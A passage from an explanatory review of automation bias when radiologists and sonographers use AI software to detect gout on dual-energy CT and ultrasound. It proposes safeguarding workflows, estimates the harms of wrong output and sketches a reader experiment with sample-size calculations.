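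A log of rejected results also leaves out commission errors, because a radiologist who defers to a wrong mark agrees with the software in the final report. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's first decision, the software's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong, which would reveal these errors.

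It would not reveal a mistake that the radiologist and the software shared from the start, such as taking calcified cartilage for urate. To find those mistakes, a department has to check some of the cases where the two agree against an independent test. Brady and colleagues suggest using the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the truth when monitoring software. That is practical, but over-reliance would make the software look more accurate than it is, because any mistake the radiologist copied into the report would be counted as correct.

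### What professional guidance and the law ask for

Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, gives detailed advice for sonographers, the professionals who perform ultrasound scans. When a sonographer disagrees with the software, Elnaeem recommends four steps:

1. Check the input, including the quality of the view, its label and any measurement points.
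2. Repeat the image or measurement by hand.
3. If the disagreement remains, record the sonographer's finding as the main result and the software's output as a discrepancy.
4. Refer the case to the responsible physician or reporting lead before anyone completes the report.

Elnaeem describes this sequence as the author's own judgment. Practising sonographers have not tested it, and no experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. The Copenhagen thyroid trial came close, but its wrong outputs occurred by chance and in only five patients.

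Elnaeem also advises that output more reassuring than the sonographer's own view should never lower the recorded level of concern without a physician's review. Elnaeem bases this advice on Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which readers accepted reassuring errors more readily than alarming ones. However, beginners in that experiment were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high, so alarming output deserves the same caution.

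Brady and colleagues ask hospitals to test software on their own patients before using it, and to consider how likely staff are to notice each kind of error. In gout, a radiologist can see and question a mark on calcified cartilage, but no mark prompts them to check for a sparse deposit that the scanner has left uncoloured.

They also recommend rechecking the software at least once a year and whenever it or the equipment changes. In their example, an update to commercial breast-screening software changed the share of women recalled so much that users had to reset its threshold. Writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) say radiologists should still regard AI as an optional aid. They add that commercial breast ultrasound tools lack studies of what happened after hospitals adopted them.

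Elnaeem explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret the output, recognise automation bias, and override or stop the system. Medical software falls under these rules if it is a covered product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent conformity assessment. Whether a gout program qualifies therefore depends on its design and intended use.

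Li and Wang, citing the European Commission's July 2026 update, report that the rules for this group of products apply from 2 August 2028. Existing medical-device law continues to apply in the meantime. Article 14 sets design requirements, but a reader who can recognise automation bias may still follow a wrong mark.

The main recommendations rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Recommendation | Tested or judgment |
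|---|---|
| Read the scan before seeing the output | Tested on mammograms, with almost no effect on following wrong advice |
| Show a heatmap | Tested on mammograms, with a large effect that the order of rounds may partly explain |
| Outline the suspicious area | Tested on chest X-rays, with fewer missed cancers in a small experiment |
| Keep the output out of the patient's file | Tested on chest X-rays, with slightly fewer false alarms |
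| Record the first answer, the output and the final answer | Judgment |
| Follow fixed steps after a disagreement | Judgment |
| Check the software yearly and after updates | Judgment, supported by a real change in recall rates |
| Train with deliberately wrong output and practise without software | Judgment |

### A workflow for dual-energy CT

The sequence below is a proposal for how a hospital could combine these safeguards, and all the tests behind it were done outside gout. It would probably add more time per scan than the five to seven seconds that the Mayo program saved.

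1. The radiologist reads the scan without the deep-learning output, starting with the grey images and then adding the scanner's colours. They record whether urate is present, how sure they are and what they would advise next. The advice belongs in the record because some residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues chose the right category but followed a wrong estimate when choosing the next step. (Reading first: tested, with little effect. Starting in grey and recording the answer: judgment.)

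2. The program shows its marks on the scan, not just a verdict for the patient. The radiologist checks every mark. They also look again at the base of the big toe or the tendon below the kneecap if the scan includes them, even if the program marked nothing there, as Christiansen and colleagues' results suggest. (Showing the location: tested. The extra search: judgment.)

3. If the radiologist and the program disagree about a spot, the radiologist checks its position, its density and the ratio between the two energies. The Mayo program does not receive the density or the ratio, so they add new evidence. A ratio well above that of urate would be a reason to suspect calcium. If doubt remains, a second radiologist reads the scan without seeing the output or the first answer. (Judgment.)

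4. If the disputed spot would decide whether the patient starts urate-lowering treatment, the radiologist reports it as uncertain and advises a joint fluid test. A single speck in someone with few other signs of gout would qualify, but an extra spot in someone with a proven tophus would not. The fluid should come from the joint in question if a clinician can reach it, and a negative result does not rule out gout. (Judgment about when to use an established test.)

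5. The department stores the first answer, the program's output and version, the final answer and the reason for any change. Every few months, a radiologist reviews the changed answers and a random sample of agreements, using fluid results where they exist. (Judgment.)

6. The department keeps a fixed set of scans from patients with known diagnoses, including early gout, CPP disease and osteoarthritis of the knee. It runs the program on them every year and after each software update. Old scans cannot reveal the effect of a new scanner or a new method of image reconstruction, so those changes require a check on new scans too. (Judgment.)

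### A workflow for joint ultrasound

Ultrasound needs a different sequence because the operator supplies the images and can go back for more while the patient is still there.

1. The operator scans a fixed list of views, tilts the probe, turns down the gain and bends the joint. They then record their impression, their certainty and the next step they would advise. (Bending the joint to separate MSU from CPP: tested without software. Recording the answer: judgment.)

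2. The operator chooses and saves the frames before running the software and keeps all of them. This stops the output from influencing which images count. (Judgment, based on the different answers S-Detect gave for the same thyroid nodule.)

3. The software gives a result for each frame and shows where it found the evidence. As Li and Wang recommend, it gives no result if the image falls outside what it can handle, which might mean a poor frame or an unfamiliar joint. (Showing the location: tested on chest X-rays. Withholding a result: judgment.)

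4. If the operator disagrees with the output, they follow Elnaeem's four steps but repeat each disputed view only once and keep both frames. Without a limit, repeating the image could become a search for the desired answer. At the specificity that Du and colleagues reported, and assuming independent errors, even two frames of a healthy joint would produce at least one false alarm 22% of the time. (Judgment.)

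5. If the disputed sign would decide the treatment, the operator takes joint fluid or refers the patient to someone who can. A bright line that could be either MSU or CPP is a good reason. A result of "no double contour" should not cancel a fluid test that the operator already thought necessary. (Judgment.)

6. The department reviews changed answers and a sample of agreements, separating the results by operator and by view. It checks the software again after an update, a new probe, a change in the machine's settings or a shift in the kind of patients it scans. If wrong outputs start to cluster, it stops using the software until it has found the cause. (Judgment.)

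## Estimating the harm of wrong output in a gout work-up

Both workflows send a patient for a joint fluid test when a disputed finding would decide treatment. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how often the software misleads readers and how much harm follows. No study has measured either in gout, but evidence on treatment, infection and fluid testing allows rough estimates.

### When a false positive leads to treatment

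A false positive can supply half the points needed to classify someone as having gout, but in a clinic its effect on treatment matters more. Gamala, Linn-Rasker and colleagues (2018), in *Gouty arthritis*, reviewed the records of 147 Dutch patients who had a DECT scan for suspected gout. After the scan, doctors started a urate-lowering drug in 29 patients, increased the treatment in one and stopped it in three. Thirty patients met the 2015 classification criteria only because their scan was positive.

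Some of these patients may not have had gout. Of the 75 with positive scans, 41 also had a fluid test, and 25 of those tests found no MSU. Either microscopy missed the crystals or the scan was wrong. Gamala and colleagues report that doctors still considered everyone with a positive scan to have gout a year later, but a doctor who has accepted a diagnosis may have little reason to reconsider it. They also conclude that DECT made prescribers more confident, although they measured prescriptions, not confidence.

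A mistaken diagnosis of gout can last for years. According to EULAR's *New Insights in Gout Clinical Management* (2026), current guidelines recommend lifelong urate-lowering treatment, with some scope to reduce or stop it in remission. A patient without gout who has no further attacks will seem to be responding to the drug. Staying well after stopping it does not show that the patient never had gout either. EULAR describes a trial of 309 gout patients in remission, in which 62.9% of those assigned to try stopping met the remission criteria in the final six months, compared with 79.2% of those who continued.

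Most people tolerate allopurinol, the usual first drug for gout, but it can cause a severe hypersensitivity reaction. *Comparison between the HLA-B∗58 : 01 Allele and Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms* gives annual rates for Taiwan of 4.68 reactions and 0.39 deaths per 1,000 new users. At those rates, starting 10,000 people without gout on allopurinol would cause about 47 reactions and four deaths. The risk is partly genetic, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

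Not every false positive leads to treatment. *What are the core recommendations for gout management* found that guidelines differ on when to start. The British guideline, described in *Management of gout following 2016/2017 European (EULAR) and British (BSR) guidelines*, recommends offering treatment to every patient with gout. The 2020 American guideline is narrower. *Guideline Concordance and Documentation of Allopurinol Initiation Across Clinical Specialties* (Aboabat, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its criteria for treatment as tophi, joint damage on X-ray, repeated attacks, or a first attack along with kidney disease, urinary stones or a very high blood urate.

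A green spot on DECT is not on that list, but it could persuade a doctor to count earlier unexplained attacks as gout. Doctors also prescribe outside the guideline. At one hospital in Riyadh, Aboabat and colleagues found that 77 of 119 new allopurinol prescriptions for gout did not meet the American criteria. The true number may be lower, because the team assumed that patients with no recorded history of attacks had not had enough attacks to qualify.

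### When the scan misses gout or the doctor misses an infection

A false negative can delay treatment while attacks continue. In the Dutch study, 25 patients with negative scans, about a third of the total, had MSU in their joint fluid within the following year. These 25 patients had been ill for an average of 2.5 years, compared with 6.2 years for the other patients, which fits the earlier evidence that DECT is least sensitive in early disease. The scans may have missed more cases, because some patients with negative scans never had a fluid test.

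If the pain has a cause other than gout, clinicians need other tests to find it. Examining joint fluid can reveal calcium pyrophosphate (CPP) crystals, and culturing it can reveal bacteria. Infection is the most urgent possibility because delayed treatment can destroy the joint or kill the patient.

Even a correct finding of urate does not rule out infection. In *Prevalence and characteristics of concomitant septic and crystal-induced arthritis*, Duangkum, Saengmongkonpipat and colleagues (2025) studied 1,116 patients at a Thai hospital who had crystals in their joint fluid. Forty-five of them (4%) also had bacteria in the same joint, and seven of the 45 died. The proportion was 11% in *Multi-centre evaluation of Gram stain in the diagnosis of septic arthritis*, which counted tests for bacterial DNA as well as cultures.

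A doctor could therefore be wrong to stop looking for infection in a swollen knee even when the radiologist has correctly identified urate. The choice of treatment makes this mistake more dangerous. Lampejo and Bhatt (2026), in *Letter to the Editor*, note that doctors withhold steroids, a common treatment for gout attacks, when they suspect infection. If a confident report of gout removed that suspicion, the patient might receive steroids while the joint was infected. A reader study that scored only the diagnosis of gout would count the radiologist's answer as correct.

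Joint fluid tests do not always show quickly whether a joint is infected. Doctors often treat a count above 50,000 white cells per cubic millimetre as a sign of infection, but Luo, Jarvis and colleagues (2020), in *Synovial Cell Count Poorly Predicts Septic Arthritis*, found this threshold unreliable in patients with crystals. Among the Thai patients who had both crystals and infection, 15 of the 38 with a recorded count were at or below that level. A Gram stain, which can show bacteria under the microscope within hours, was positive in only 16 of the 45, so doctors had to rely on the culture for the rest.

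### Fluid tests became rarer after DECT

*Evolving Role of Dual-Energy CT in the Clinical Workup of Gout* (Baffour, Ferrero and colleagues, 2022) compared how often Mayo Clinic doctors took joint fluid after a DECT scan in 100 consecutive patients from 2013 and 100 from 2019. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans reported as positive | 44 | 37 |
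| Scans reported as negative | 23 | 47 |
| Scans reported as equivocal | 33 | 16 |
| Fluid taken after any scan | 14 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Fluid taken after a negative scan | 4 of 23 | 1 of 47 |
| Fluid taken after a positive or equivocal scan | 10 of 77 | 1 of 53 |

Baffour and colleagues suggest that a better scanner reduced the number of equivocal reports and that doctors had come to trust negative ones. One radiologist later reread all the scans without seeing the original reports, and found equivocal results in 29% of the 2013 group and 11% of the 2019 group. So at least part of the drop in uncertainty came from the images or the mix of patients, rather than from radiologists reporting more boldly.

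Faghani and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a conclusive scan reduces the need for a fluid test. Doctors in the study did fewer fluid tests, but the study does not show that patients needed fewer. It did not follow patients to see how many negative scans were wrong, and it had no comparison group from 2019 without DECT. A recent review, *Dual‑Energy CT in Inflammatory Arthritis*, still describes DECT as an addition to fluid testing rather than a complete substitute.

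The radiologists in both periods worked without deep-learning marks. Software that made reports sound more certain could reduce fluid testing further, although few fluid tests were still being done by 2019. If a program had misled the radiologist about one of the 47 patients with negative scans, a later fluid test would probably not have revealed the error.

### How many deposits software has to mark

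Software can help readers find the deposits it marks and make them overlook the ones it doesn't. Suppose it marks a share *s* of true deposits. Readers using it find *g* percentage points more of the marked deposits than they would alone, and *L* points fewer of the unmarked ones. The overall effect is:

change in sensitivity = s × g − (1 − s) × L

Sensitivity rises only if the first term is larger than the second:

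s × g > (1 − s) × L

Rearranging gives the break-even share:

s > L ÷ (g + L)

Nobody has measured *L* in gout, but the loss of 32 points on unmarked cancers in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues can stand in for it. A *g* of 5 points, close to the gain that Gommers and colleagues found on mammograms, gives a break-even share of 32 ÷ 37, or about 0.86. A *g* of 8.3 points, the average gain in the Mayo DECT trial, gives 32 ÷ 40.3, or about 0.79. Both results are illustrations, not estimates for any real gout program.

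| Share of deposits marked | Change in sensitivity, 5-point gain | Change in sensitivity, 8.3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −6.1 points | −3.8 points |
| 80% | −2.4 points | +0.2 points |
| 90% | +1.3 points | +4.3 points |

The Jeonbuk program accepted 81.5% of small urate regions, which is between the two break-even shares. With a 5-point gain, readers using the program would find slightly fewer small deposits than they would alone. With an 8.3-point gain, they would find slightly more. The equivalent share for the Mayo program is unknown because its published sensitivity was measured per voxel, not per deposit.

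The estimated break-even share is probably too high, because both gains are averages over all patients with disease and so include any loss on cases the software missed. If the software did cause a loss on those cases, the gain on marked cases alone would be at least as large.

Readers' unaided performance also limits both numbers. The Mayo radiologists found gout in 32 of 36 readings without software, so no program could have raised their sensitivity by more than 11 points. Wrong output cannot make readers miss deposits they would have missed anyway. If the software misses mainly faint deposits that readers find only 10% of the time, *L* cannot exceed 10 points, and the break-even share with a 5-point gain falls to 0.67.

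### The same accuracy in a clinic where gout is rarer

In the Mayo trial, where 60% of the patients had gout, one reader using software had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 75%. The table applies that accuracy to 1,000 patients in a similar clinic and in one where only 20% have gout.

| | 60% have gout | 20% have gout |
|---|---|---|
| Gout correctly reported | 564 | 188 |
| Gout missed | 36 | 12 |
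| Gout wrongly reported | 100 | 200 |
| Gout correctly ruled out | 300 | 600 |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 48% |
| Negative predictive value | 89% | 98% |

In the second clinic, just over half of the positive reports are wrong. The accuracy in *The Clinical Utility of Dual-Energy Computed Tomography in the Diagnosis of Gout* would give a positive predictive value of 47%, so the result does not depend on one unusual reader. A prevalence of 20% is realistic for some hospitals. In the multi-centre Gram stain study, 32% of joint fluid samples from the largest contributor contained crystals, compared with 10% from the other centres.

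If all 200 people with false positives started allopurinol, the Taiwanese rates would predict about one hypersensitivity reaction in the first year. Most of the harm would probably be less dramatic, such as years of unnecessary tablets and blood tests, or a delay in finding the real cause of the pain.

Prevalence also changes the value of software that trades one type of error for another. Software that raises sensitivity by 5 points and lowers specificity by 5 would find 30 more people with gout and add 20 false positives in the first clinic, but find only 10 more and add 40 in the second. A hospital could reasonably accept the first trade-off and reject the second, especially if its doctors rarely take joint fluid before treating.

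### Why the loss in gout could differ from 32 points

Missing one deposit often does not change a gout diagnosis, because a patient may have dozens of green spots and a reader needs only one convincing deposit to recognise the disease. The 32-point loss therefore matters most for patients with a single small deposit. If the software missed a speck in a patient who also had a large tophus, the error would probably do little harm.

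The colours on a DECT scan could also reduce the loss. If the Mayo program fails to mark a deposit, the reader can still see it in green, whereas an unmarked cancer on a mammogram has no such colour. If the deposit is uncoloured, the reader would probably miss it even without the program, so the program can do little additional harm.

Lower prevalence could instead increase the loss, because readers tend to miss a larger share of cases when disease is rare. Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test set had cancer, so readers in a clinic where 20% of patients have gout might stop searching an unmarked scan sooner. Taib's readers also had little experience with AI, according to Hall, and regular users might trust it more or learn to check it better.

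The number of marks also matters. AuntMinnie reports that readers in a study by Taib and colleagues took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. A program that marked every green spot on a dual-energy CT scan of a foot could produce far more than four marks, and readers might stop checking each one.

A joint fluid test can correct some mistakes in gout diagnosis, and another attack gives the doctor another chance to test. But the Mayo figures show that doctors may rarely use it after a scan, and a negative result is weak evidence against gout. In *The Utility of Dual-Energy Computed Tomography in the Diagnosis of Gout* (Parikh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), fluid testing had low sensitivity but high positive predictive value when DECT was the reference standard.

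On ultrasound, the operator can rescan a doubtful area, which might reduce the loss. However, an operator who sees "no gout" on the screen might stop scanning before reaching the affected part of the joint. A study of stored mammograms cannot show which effect is stronger.

### An experiment that would measure the loss in gout

The missing experiment would show readers right and wrong software output at known rates and compare their answers with their unaided readings. Researchers could use stored DECT scans, so the wrong output would not affect anyone's care. A workable version could have 20 readers and 200 scans, 120 from patients with gout and 80 from patients without it. The software would fail to mark any urate in 12 of the patients with gout and would put false marks on the scans of at least 12 patients without it.

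The gout patients should include people with early disease, and all would need a diagnosis confirmed by crystals in joint fluid, so that the scan being tested plays no part in determining the correct answer. The comparison group should include people with CPP disease and osteoarthritis of the knee, in whom dual-energy CT is most likely to show false green (a false urate signal). Wherever possible, the wrong output should come from real programs, because invented errors may be unusually easy or hard to spot.

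Every reader would interpret every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. Half the readers would start with the software, to avoid the fixed order that complicated Taib and colleagues' results. A smaller group could read the scans twice without the software to show how often readers change their answers even without its influence.

For each scan, readers would record a diagnosis, their certainty as a percentage and the next step they would advise. The certainty ratings would show whether the software made readers surer of their mistakes, and the recommendations would show whether those mistakes would have led to treatment or a fluid test. An eye tracker would record whether and for how long readers looked at each unmarked deposit, which would help to separate search errors from decision errors.

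The number of readings depends on how often people change their answers. Let *d* be the drop in sensitivity that the experiment should be able to detect, and *D* the share of discordant pairs, in which a reader is right once and wrong once on the same scan. For a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a standard formula for McNemar's test gives the number of pairs:

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² ÷ d²

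With a drop of 10 points and 20% discordant pairs, this becomes:

n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.19]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 154

The experiment would therefore need about 154 pairs of readings of cases the software missed, with each pair made up of one reading with the software and one without. In about 23 pairs, the reader would find gout only without the software, and in about eight, only with it. The Mayo trial had only 36 pairs for all of its gout patients.

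If 30% of pairs were discordant, the number of readings needed would rise to about 233. Detecting a 32-point drop, as large as the one on mammograms, would take only about 28 readings if 40% of pairs were discordant.

The calculation treats every reading as independent, but one trusting reader may follow the software on many scans. A common correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of software-missed scans per reader and *ρ* measures how similar one reader's changes are. The table uses an assumed *ρ* of 0.05.

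| Readers | Software-missed scans per reader | Total readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 640 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 |
| 30 | 7 | 210 |

Recruiting more readers is therefore much more efficient than giving a few readers more scans. The correction does not account for the similarity between readings of the same scan, so researchers with enough cases should also give each reader a different set.

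If the software missed 12 of 120 gout patients, it would mark 90% of them, a more realistic rate than the 65% of cancers marked in Taib and colleagues' test set. However, reading 200 scans twice would take each person between 12 and 21 hours at the Mayo radiologists' unaided speeds.

An ultrasound version would have to include live scanning. Operators would examine the same patients on two days, once with software and once without, and save every frame. Researchers could then tell whether a missed deposit was absent from the saved frames or visible but overlooked. Few patients could tolerate 20 operators scanning a painful joint twice, so the study would probably need several hospitals.
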